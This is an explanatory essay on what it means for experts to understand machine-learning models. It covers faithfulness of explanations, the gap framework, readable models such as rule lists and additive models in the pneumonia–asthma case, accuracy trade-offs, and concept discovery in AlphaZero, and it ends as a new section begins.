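# Explaining machine-learning models to experts: what counts as understanding a model, and what it does for trust and oversight

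## The world, the model and what the expert believes about the model

A learned model is a rule that a computer has fitted to data and that turns inputs into outputs. Such models help to diagnose skin cancer, score loan applications, detect fraud and search for planets around other stars. In older software, a programmer writes the rule by hand and so decides what the program will do with each input. In machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators specify only how the algorithm learns to make predictions from examples.

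Even the people who made a learned model may not understand it. A deep neural network, the type of model behind many recent successes, consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Its owners can print out every number in it, but this helps them little, because the units interact in such complicated ways that nobody can easily match their activity to features a person would recognise in the data. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls this sort of calculation epistemically opaque, because it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. Some learned models are simple enough for anyone to follow, such as a small decision tree, which is a chart of questions with a prediction at the end of each branch.

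Different kinds of expert want different things from a model. A domain expert, such as a radiologist or a loan officer, is skilled in the task the model performs but may not know any machine learning. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, take such a person's main goal to be better decisions, so a radiologist wants to know whether there is a tumour and cares about the model as far as it helps with that. Model builders care most about where the model goes wrong, since they can change it. Auditors have to establish whether its outputs and errors comply with laws and regulations. The detail a builder needs may overwhelm a doctor, and a regulator may not be satisfied with the short explanation that suits the doctor.

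In this field, an explanation is information meant to help someone understand why a model gives its outputs. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. If the model is readable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation, the loan officer can see how many points it added for income and subtracted for debts. If it isn't, a separate method can produce an explanation after training, called a post hoc explanation. A local explanation covers this one refusal, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the refusal. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to approval, such as an income £4,000 higher.

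An explanation is faithful to the extent that it is true of what the model computes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfaithful explanation of a credit decision, which cites stable employment even though the model does not use it. Faithfulness matters to experts because a model may have learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. An unfaithful explanation can hide the shortcut by citing a medically plausible reason instead.

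Having an explanation and understanding a model are also different things. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that a deduction of a network's output from its parts remains an explanation however long it grows, and that the added length only makes it harder for a person to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction between the terms rather stipulative, and object that computer scientists who try to make a model interpretable do not usually have a complete explanation that just needs simplifying. On either usage, an explanation alone does not determine whether an expert has understood, because understanding is a fact about the expert.

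An expert can understand a model and still disagree with it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) imagine a model that predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The model is comprehensible because everyone can apply its rule without a mistake, but it is not what they call justifiable, because it conflicts with what everyone knows about weather. They call a model plausible if its users find it convincing and will accept it. An expert who responds favourably to an explanation may mean that the model is comprehensible, justifiable or plausible.

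### Three gaps

*How incorporating feedback mechanisms in a DSS affects DSS evaluations* (Kayande, De Bruyn and colleagues, 2009), a study of business software, examines why people avoid decision support systems (programs that recommend decisions on the basis of a model) even where the recommendations improve results. Its framework compares the user's mental model of a situation, the program's decision model, and reality, which people observe only in part and after the event. Gap 1 lies between the user's mental model and the decision model, Gap 2 between the decision model and reality, and Gap 3 between the user's mental model and reality.

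Statisticians who build better models are working on Gap 2. Kayande and colleagues worked on Gap 1, and their case for doing so rests on a simple relation. If one treats the gaps as distances, then

Gap 3 ≤ Gap 1 + Gap 2.

When the decision model is nearly right, a user whose understanding comes to match it will be nearly right too. The framework explicitly assumes that Gap 2 is small and that the user's own picture is less accurate than the model's. If the model is bad, the inequality gives no assurance that the user will be nearly right, and a user who closes Gap 1 adopts the model's mistakes.

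To speak of a gap in someone's beliefs one has to measure the beliefs, and asking people to describe their own reasoning is a poor way to do it. The earlier working paper, Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006), *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, describes an indirect way. Participants played the direct-marketing manager of a charity and rated 20 past donors from 0 to 100 as targets for an appeal. They saw four facts about each donor: how recently, how often and how generously the person had given, and the person's age. A regression of the ratings on the four facts then yielded the weights that the participant had in effect placed on them. The distance from the truth was

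D = √( Σⱼ ωⱼ (βⱼ − β′ⱼ)² ),

where βⱼ is the true weight of fact j, β′ⱼ the participant's weight, and ωⱼ the true importance of that fact. Frequency of giving had an importance of 40 and the size of past gifts an importance of 10, so a participant who misjudged frequency by some amount was twice as far out as one who misjudged gift size by the same amount. The researchers also gave the program the true weights, which made Gap 2 vanish on average and Gap 1 equal to Gap 3. That is a reasonable simplification for an experiment on what makes users value a system. No hospital can count on it.

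Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, applied the framework to a case where the condition often fails. They studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages, with vocabularies of tens of thousands to millions of words. They argued that even if such a model is more accurate than its users overall, the user is right and the model wrong on many pages. A user who asks for an explanation because something looks odd may discover a flaw. When the builders repair it, the model moves towards the user's view, rather than the user towards the model's. This usually brings the model closer to reality too. Martens and Provost concede that a mistaken user could pull it further away, but they don't examine this possibility.

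They also divided the single user into customers, managers and developers, and separated two things each of them might come to understand: the world and the model. That gives two gaps for each of the three roles, and the gap between the model and reality brings the total to seven. The split between world and model is the more important addition. In one of their examples, a classifier labelled a page as adult content, and removing six words, including "welcome", would have changed the label. Adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, so what looks like a fault in the model reflects a fact about the web.

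Understanding a model is often different from understanding the world it makes predictions about. Martens and colleagues distinguish between asking why a system refused someone credit and asking why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from a stand-in for the real cause, and then even a perfectly faithful answer to the first question does not answer the second. A doctor who reads an explanation of a model's output as an explanation of the disease has confused the two questions. According to Martens and colleagues, even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble with the distinction.

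### Three functions and what a person believes about them

The mental model in Kayande's framework describes the market, not the program. A doctor who could predict every output of a diagnostic model, and who correctly believed a fifth of them were wrong, would count as having a large Gap 1 even though she knows the model very well. In the AI literature, "mental model" usually means, more broadly, what a person believes about how a system works and when it fails. Chen and colleagues give a notation that distinguishes these beliefs.

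For a case x, let f(x) be the true answer and g(x) the model's output. The model's error is

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.

These three functions exist whether or not anybody understands them. A person has an approximation of each, which Chen and colleagues mark with a raised H for "human": fᴴ is what she believes about the right answers, gᴴ is what she believes the model will output, and zᴴ is where she believes the model errs. Her approximations draw on what she knows or assumes about the task, such as where the prostate lies and that dark areas on a scan are associated with tumours. These assumptions may be false, but Chen and colleagues prove that without any of them, an explanation drawn from the model alone cannot improve fᴴ or zᴴ more than seeing the output does.

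| The fact | The person's belief | How researchers test the belief |
|---|---|---|
| f(x), the true answer | fᴴ(x) | They score the person's own final decisions, usually made with the model's output in view |
| g(x), the model's output | gᴴ(x) | They hide the output and ask for a prediction of it, ask how it would change if the input changed, or ask which input mattered most |
| z(x), whether the model errs | zᴴ(x) | They show the output and ask whether it is right, or record when the person follows it and when she overrides it |

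On this approach, perfect understanding means 100 per cent accuracy on the test. The prediction tests of gᴴ measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output for a given input. The last test in the table measures reliance, which means acting on a model's advice rather than saying that one trusts it. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows advice that is right and overrides advice that is wrong. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that had tested explanations on people with quantitative measures, and they knew of no behavioural measure outside the table's three rows. They excluded ratings of how useful or tiring people found an explanation, so a study that reports only satisfaction measures none of the three.

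Once people see the model's output g(x) for a case, testing whether they can predict it is pointless. If the task also has only two possible answers, calling a displayed "yes" wrong amounts to answering "no", so the tests of fᴴ and zᴴ become one test. When people already know the right answers, as in sorting news stories by topic, they need only see the output to spot an error. In tasks where they don't, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend, an experiment may find better final decisions without showing why. Participants may have learned when to distrust the model, or they may have learned something about the task itself from the model's outputs.

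The idea of testing people to find out whether a model is understandable predates this notation. In 1988 Donald Michie, an early British AI researcher, set out three standards for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches the result to a human, who then performs better than someone who has studied the data alone. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, ran the first trial of the ultra-strong standard, using a program that learns logical rules. Their participants could not work out a relational concept from the examples, but could apply the program's definition of it correctly to new cases. Calling a learner ultra-strong in Michie's sense is thus a claim about fᴴ, because it means that the person gets better at the task. *The Past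 and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes ultra-strong learning a central objective for AI systems that do science, so that people do not have to accept machine discoveries on authority.

### Two experts, one model

The measures of understanding can rank two experts in opposite order, as an invented example shows. A model sorts 100 scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" and gets 20 of them wrong. Two radiologists go through all 100. For each scan, they predict the model's output, then see it and say whether it is wrong. Expert A predicts the output correctly for 90 scans but recognises only 5 of the 20 errors. Expert B predicts it correctly for 65 scans and recognises 15 of the errors.

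A scores much higher than B on gᴴ. B's 65 is weak, because a colleague who always knew the true diagnosis and guessed that the model would get it right would have predicted 80 outputs correctly. A made 10 wrong predictions. Even if all 10 were on the 20 scans that the model misread, A correctly predicted the model's output on the other 10. But A objected to only 5 of the model's errors, so on at least 5 scans A knew what the model would output and agreed with the wrong answer. We can't tell from these scores whether A learned to read scans as the model does, mistakes included, or shared those mistakes from the start.

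For treating patients, B looks like the better radiologist. If each expert overrides all the errors they recognise and nothing else, A ends with 85 correct diagnoses and B with 95, against 80 for the model alone. This is a large assumption, because we don't yet know how often each of them raises a false alarm by rejecting a correct output. Ten false alarms would bring B down to A's level, supposing that A has none, and with more than 15, B would do worse than the model alone. The number of recognised errors therefore means little without the number of false alarms. The percentage of correct judgements can also mislead, since a radiologist who never objects is right about z on 80 scans out of 100.

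An auditor who has to say how the model will treat a group of patients would prefer A's knowledge to B's, but not A's opinion on whether that treatment is correct. A builder could ask B to point out the model's errors and A to help work out what the model responded to when it made them. A understands the model better in the ordinary sense of knowing what it will do, but a hospital might well be making a mistake if it promoted A to supervise the model for that reason.

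### From printed rules to four views

Explanation looked simpler in early systems. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infectious diseases, used rules that its makers had acquired from experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's history of the work, reports that Edward Shortliffe first added a command to display the current rule to help with debugging. The team then had the rules translated into English, and Randall Davis developed the commands WHY and HOW. In a session reproduced by Scott, Clancey and colleagues in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, the program asks whether an infection began in hospital and the user types WHY. The screen then shows the current rule, the conditions already established and the conclusion that the answer would support. A later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an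 acceptable system of this kind. Printing the rule was faithful because the program ran on that rule, but it left out the medical reasons behind it, an omission that mattered particularly to students. Learned models come with no such text. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) tried to provide something similar through a comprehensibility postulate, which held that the descriptions a machine learns should "bear similarity to human knowledge representations". Fürnkranz and colleagues complain that, in practice, researchers reduced the postulate to a preference for small models. As late as 2000, Michael Pazzani wrote that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible.

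Researchers now disagree about what, if anything, should replace MYCIN's printed rule. Some still want experts to be able to follow the model's own workings, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin warns that post hoc explanations of opaque models are often unreliable. The philosopher Andrés Páez thinks a good approximation is enough, since people can also gain understanding in other ways, such as from simpler models that show roughly how the opaque one works. A different tradition goes back to Bas van Fraassen's theory that an explanation answers a why-question. A doctor and a patient who both ask why the patient fell ill may need different answers, one about medical conditions and one about habits, and an explanation of a model must likewise answer the expert's own question. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as justified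 outputs and freedom from bias, and should pursue those goals directly. Those who take this argument furthest hold that tested reliability matters more than understanding.

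## The view that experts must be able to follow the model's own workings

Courts and hospitals use learned models for decisions on which a person's liberty or life can depend. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use readable models for such decisions instead of relying on post hoc explanations of opaque ones. She counts a model as opaque if its calculation is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if its owner keeps it secret. She accepts opaque models as a research tool, for instance to find out how accurately any model can predict from a given dataset.

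Rudin's main argument is against the many post hoc methods that fit a simpler model to an opaque model's outputs and offer the simpler model as the explanation. If the simpler model matched the original exactly, she reasons, nobody would need the original. So as long as the original stays in use, the simpler model must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a judge deciding one defendant's case does not know which group it falls into. Rudin concludes that the judge can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

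This argument does not apply to every explanation. A bank can rerun its model with £4,000 added to a rejected applicant's income. If the output changes to approval, the statement that the applicant would have been approved with £4,000 more income is exactly true of the model, although it leaves most of the model undescribed. Rudin objects to such counterfactual explanations for a different reason. Judges and loan officers often know things that the model leaves out, and the explanations do not help them work out how much those things should change the result.

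An imitation can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score whose formula is secret, in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model gave weight to race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in all her datasets, so an imitation can give weight to race even if the original never uses it. She would call such an imitation a summary of the model's predictions rather than an explanation. An auditor may still object that the scores differ by race without making any claim about the formula.

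Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses them.

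Secrecy and complexity also cause practical problems. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, so judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know they need to. Its calculation also uses more than 130 entries. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all forms will contain an error. For 130 independent entries, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

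The model she offers in its place fits in a sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list and COMPAS make each kind of error at similar rates. A program called CORELS found the rules by minimising

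(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ set to 0.01, each additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the program uses theorems to discard most of them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

### Following the whole calculation or checking its parts

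A person can carry out a short rule list from start to finish. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reproduces one that predicts the risk of stroke. A patient over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) has a risk of 58.9 per cent. Otherwise, a patient with a cerebrovascular disorder has a risk of 47.8 per cent, and so on down to 8.7 per cent for those who match no rule. A doctor who has read the list can predict its output for any patient and see how the conditions work together. Rudin thinks this requires a very small model, since people can handle only about seven things at once.

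Larger models may still allow an expert to check each part separately, a property that *Interpretable machine learning* calls modularity. The main example is the generalised additive model. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, such as death from pneumonia, its formula is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₙ(xₙ).

Each x is one fact about the patient, and each s is a curve that converts that fact into points. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so one extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7 for any patient. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Some versions add terms sᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which give points for a combination of two facts, and an expert can view each term as a coloured grid. The most widely used modern version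 is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM).

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this type to data on pneumonia patients. Their figures can be used to work through the prediction for a hypothetical woman of 82 with a temperature above 41.5 °C, whose other characteristics contribute nothing to it.

| Part of the model | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
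| Age 82 | +0.2 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.0 |
| Everything else | 0 |
| Total | −1.0 |

Her risk of death is 1 / (1 + e¹·⁰), or 27 per cent, against 10 per cent for a patient at the baseline. A patient under 50 gets −0.27 for age, so with the same fever his risk would be about 19 per cent. This explanation of the prediction is exact, because the model does the same sum.

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, 46 for single facts and 10 for pairs. A doctor could read through them all in an afternoon, but she could not hold them in mind together and predict the output for a new patient, as she could with the stroke list. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients, and admitted that six terms "cannot tell the full story". A doctor could inspect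 all 4,456 terms, but if she sees only six, she still has only a partial explanation, even if each of the six is exact. Rudin accepts that readability comes in degrees, since some models let people understand how all the variables relate jointly, while others only obey a constraint, such as that the output must rise with a certain input.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case for readable models began in the mid-1990s, when Cost-Effective HealthCare funded a large project to evaluate machine learning on medical problems. One aim was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Unnecessary admission costs money and exposes weak patients to infection. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model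 assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The project also tried a program that learns rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its output. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the data correctly. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that they tend to seek care sooner. The treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general.

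Acting on the rule would have denied asthmatics that treatment. The records show how often asthmatics die when hospitals treat them aggressively, but a doctor deciding on admission needs to know how often they would die at home. Suppose that asthma carried −0.3 points, an invented figure, and that the 82-year-old in the example had it. Her predicted risk would fall from 27 to 21 per cent, and a hospital that admitted only patients above 25 per cent would send her home because of a condition that puts her in greater danger. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake, because those asthmatics had received intensive care too. Researchers also cannot ethically withhold care from asthmatics to collect the missing data.

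The team concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as leaving out the asthma variable, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, because although its asthma weight was also wrong, they could easily see and change it.

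Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent had died. The additive model again gave negative points for asthma. It also gave them for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana adds heart disease to the list and says that nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. This supports the decision to reject the networks, because the data contained other dangerous patterns. It also shows a limit of reading one model to learn about another, since the networks could have learned the chest pain pattern even though the rule learner had produced no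 rule about it.

The curves also revealed problems in the data. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that there were no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had entered every normal rate as 0. The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first jump. They suggest that the second may reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out an artefact of the fitting. An expert who can follow a curve may still not know why it has that shape. Adding or removing variables and retraining the model would also have changed some of the other curves.

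In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what patients will cost under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. So a reader has to know what the model is for before she can call its asthma curve a mistake.

The asthma case is limited evidence for readable models in general. Nobody looked inside the 1990s networks to confirm that they had learned the asthma pattern, although it would be surprising if they had not. The fault was also easy to spot, because it was in a single term and contradicted something every doctor knows. The 2015 paper includes no experiment in which doctors search a model for faults, and such experiments are needed to find out whether people follow readable models better.

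### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that a model does not have to give up accuracy to become readable, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure). She calls the opposite assumption, which many researchers make, a myth. She also thinks the usual comparisons are unfair, because researchers train each method only once, on a fixed table. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on fixed data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were small and readable.

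The results of Caruana and colleagues fit her claim. Their AUC scores are below. A random forest averages many decision trees, and boosted trees add up many small ones.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
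| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table does not include the neural network that started the discussion. Elsewhere in the paper, Caruana and colleagues say it beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data, which would put it level with the best additive model or slightly ahead.

Newer and broader comparisons are less favourable to EBMs. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data by Elo, the rating system used in chess, treating each dataset as a match. A tuned ensemble of EBMs scored 1,292, and a single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, scored 1,236. The boosted-tree program LightGBM scored 1,532 and the leading neural network 1,569. The 240-point gap between LightGBM and the EBM ensemble means that LightGBM would beat the ensemble on about four datasets out of five. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the benchmark also compares each method's error with that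 of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 14.4 per cent lower than the EBM ensemble's and 8.3 per cent lower than LightGBM's.

Opaque models have since improved. In the November 2026 results for the same benchmark in *TabAbax* (2026), a pre-trained model called Kumo-Tabular leads with a rating of 1,957, while LightGBM has 1,410. These ratings are not directly comparable with those from other editions, because the set of competitors has changed, but the gap of nearly 550 points within this edition implies that Kumo-Tabular beats LightGBM about 96 per cent of the time. Since EBMs were already behind LightGBM in 2025, they have very probably fallen further behind the leader. *TabAbax* also covers a second benchmark of 142 datasets. Linear models, the simplest additive kind, took the bottom three places on its regression tasks, in which models predict a number.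 On its classification tasks, in which they predict a category, a tuned ensemble of linear models finished just above a tuned random forest.

The performance of readable methods varies a good deal between datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 of these methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, perform best on regression tasks. No method leads consistently on classification tasks, and the standard measures of a dataset's complexity do not help predict which one will do best. Methods that aim for very small models also take much longer to train. This supports Rudin's admission that readable models take more effort, though she thinks the effort is small compared with the harm of a flawed decision in a court or hospital.

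*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) finds what it calls a real accuracy cost, with an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one. The additive model used smooth curves called splines, which Caruana and colleagues had found less accurate than curves built from small trees, so a better additive model might have closed part of the gap. Even the full gap amounts to only 17 more correctly ranked pairs per thousand. A hospital could reasonably give that up for the chance to find an asthma rule, particularly as the rule would have improved the model's score on the hospital's own records. But it is no longer fair to say that, on tabular data, readable models are as accurate as opaque ones, and a hospital that has to choose should try both on its own data. Rudin proposes a similar rule for companies, which would have to report how accurate a readable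 model is before selling an opaque one.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argues for additive models only on problems with a moderate number of meaningful features. Images meet neither condition. An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for each pixel's brightness, but one pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, and moving the camera slightly can change every pixel. Whether a scan shows a tumour depends on how thousands of pixels combine. Individual words mean more than pixels, but a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says more generally that additive models lose accuracy wherever interactions among many inputs dominate, but stay competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets.

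Rudin grants that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there. She argues that designers can still build in some readability without losing accuracy, for instance by having a network compare a new image with stored cases. A radiologist could then see which earlier scan the network matched with the new one, but usually could not follow how it measured the similarity, because that calculation runs through many opaque layers. For language, no readable model performs as well as the large networks.

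### Recovering the mechanism inside a network

When no readable model works well enough, an expert who wants to follow the actual workings has to recover them from a trained network. Research that tries to do this is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) contrast it with functional interpretation, which relates a network's inputs to its outputs. A mechanistic account explains how the mathematical operations inside the network carry out the task. The aim is the same as Rudin's, but an unfinished account is open to her objection to imitations, because it leaves out some of what the network does.

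Chess suits this work because programs play it far better than people and experts can judge the results. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside the network for concepts that human players use and found many strong correspondences. Their method can find only concepts that people have already named.

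Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for ideas that humans lack. When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, which they represent by a vector v. They took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and an inferior line from the same search, and looked for a vector that satisfies

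v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the inferior one. The product measures how strongly the concept is present, so the vector stands for something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of. Other vectors stand for something the plan avoids, and for those the inequality is reversed. Among the solutions, the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.

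To find unusual ideas, the researchers used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters to the vectors, the first of which tested whether another program could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The second filter compared the network's responses to AlphaZero's games with its responses to games between grandmasters, and kept a vector only if it was easier to reconstruct from the responses to AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original vectors.

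Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

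| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it matches 7 of 16. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2.

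Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept is one observation, no set of whole-number changes that matches their counts gives a standard error below about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the 7 implied by the published figures. The study also had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied strong moves unrelated to the concepts. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they think players this strong look for surprising moves anyway, and they call the result a proof of concept.

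One of the concepts illustrates the difficulty the grandmasters faced. In the first of two example puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out better. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before training and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term ends, but warn that this description may be incomplete and that it is unclear exactly what the examples have in common.

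The grandmasters therefore became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves (gᴴ) and, since it plays far better than they do, probably better at chess in these positions (fᴴ). But they learned from examples, as chess students usually do, without a description of what the network computes. Michie's standard for ultra-strong learning required a machine to state its knowledge in symbols as well as teach it, and here the knowledge was not stated in symbols. The study is therefore less useful to people who want to follow the model's workings than to those who want to learn from the model.

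### How complete the accounts are, and whether there is only one

A concept vector identifies something that a layer of the network represents. A full account of the mechanism would also explain how earlier layers compute it and how later layers use it. Schut and colleagues mapped how their concepts relate to known ones, such as control of space, but they did not trace the calculation from the board to the move. They also note that their method may miss concepts that do not correspond to a single direction.

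Other recent work suggests that the parts of a model that are hardest to describe matter most for its performance. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, with 270 million parameters, that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent if a concept were present in half the positions. An account of this network in human chess concepts would therefore cover the early layers fairly well but little of the deeper ones.

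Physicists who use machine learning have accepted a weaker standard. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, count a model as interpretable if people can understand its inner workings or approximate them. They ask separately whether scientists can connect what they find with existing knowledge of the subject. This second step often fails. For example, researchers can examine the image features a network has learned without being able to relate them to anything physically meaningful. The asthma curve also needed both steps, because the negative points came from the formula but explaining them required medical knowledge.

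A further objection is that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two switches is on might check whether at least one is on and stay silent if both are. Or it might check for "first on, second off" and for "second on, first off", and sound in either case. Both designs respond identically to every setting of the switches, so watching the alarm can't reveal which one it uses. Mechanistic researchers can also disable parts of a system. Disabling the component that detects when both switches are on would make the first alarm sound in that case, while the second alarm has no such component. But a large network may contain both arrangements at once, so that disabling either one changes nothing. Researchers also have to decide which groups of units count as a component, and different groupings can support different explanations.

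A version of this problem arose in the AlphaZero study because many vectors can satisfy the same inequalities. Schut and colleagues added comparisons with additional inferior lines to reduce the number of solutions, then chose the one with the smallest entries. This is sensible, but it relies on a preference for simple concepts, and AlphaZero's own calculation may not be organised that way.

Several readable models can fit the same data about equally well. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) fits additive models to datasets that include the pneumonia records, and finds that different fitting algorithms lead to different insights. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) finds many additive models with similar accuracy and different curves. This is a serious problem for a doctor who hopes to learn about pneumonia from the model, because another curve might have fitted the patients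 equally well. She still knows how her hospital's model works, because it uses exactly the curves on her screen. With a neural network, there may be several equally good explanations of the installed model itself.

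## The view that a good approximation of the model is enough

Nobody has traced the full mechanism of most opaque models in use, and few doctors would have time to study it. Philosophers who defend approximation think a doctor can understand a model without knowing its full mechanism, because scientists understand many things through scientific models they know to be false.

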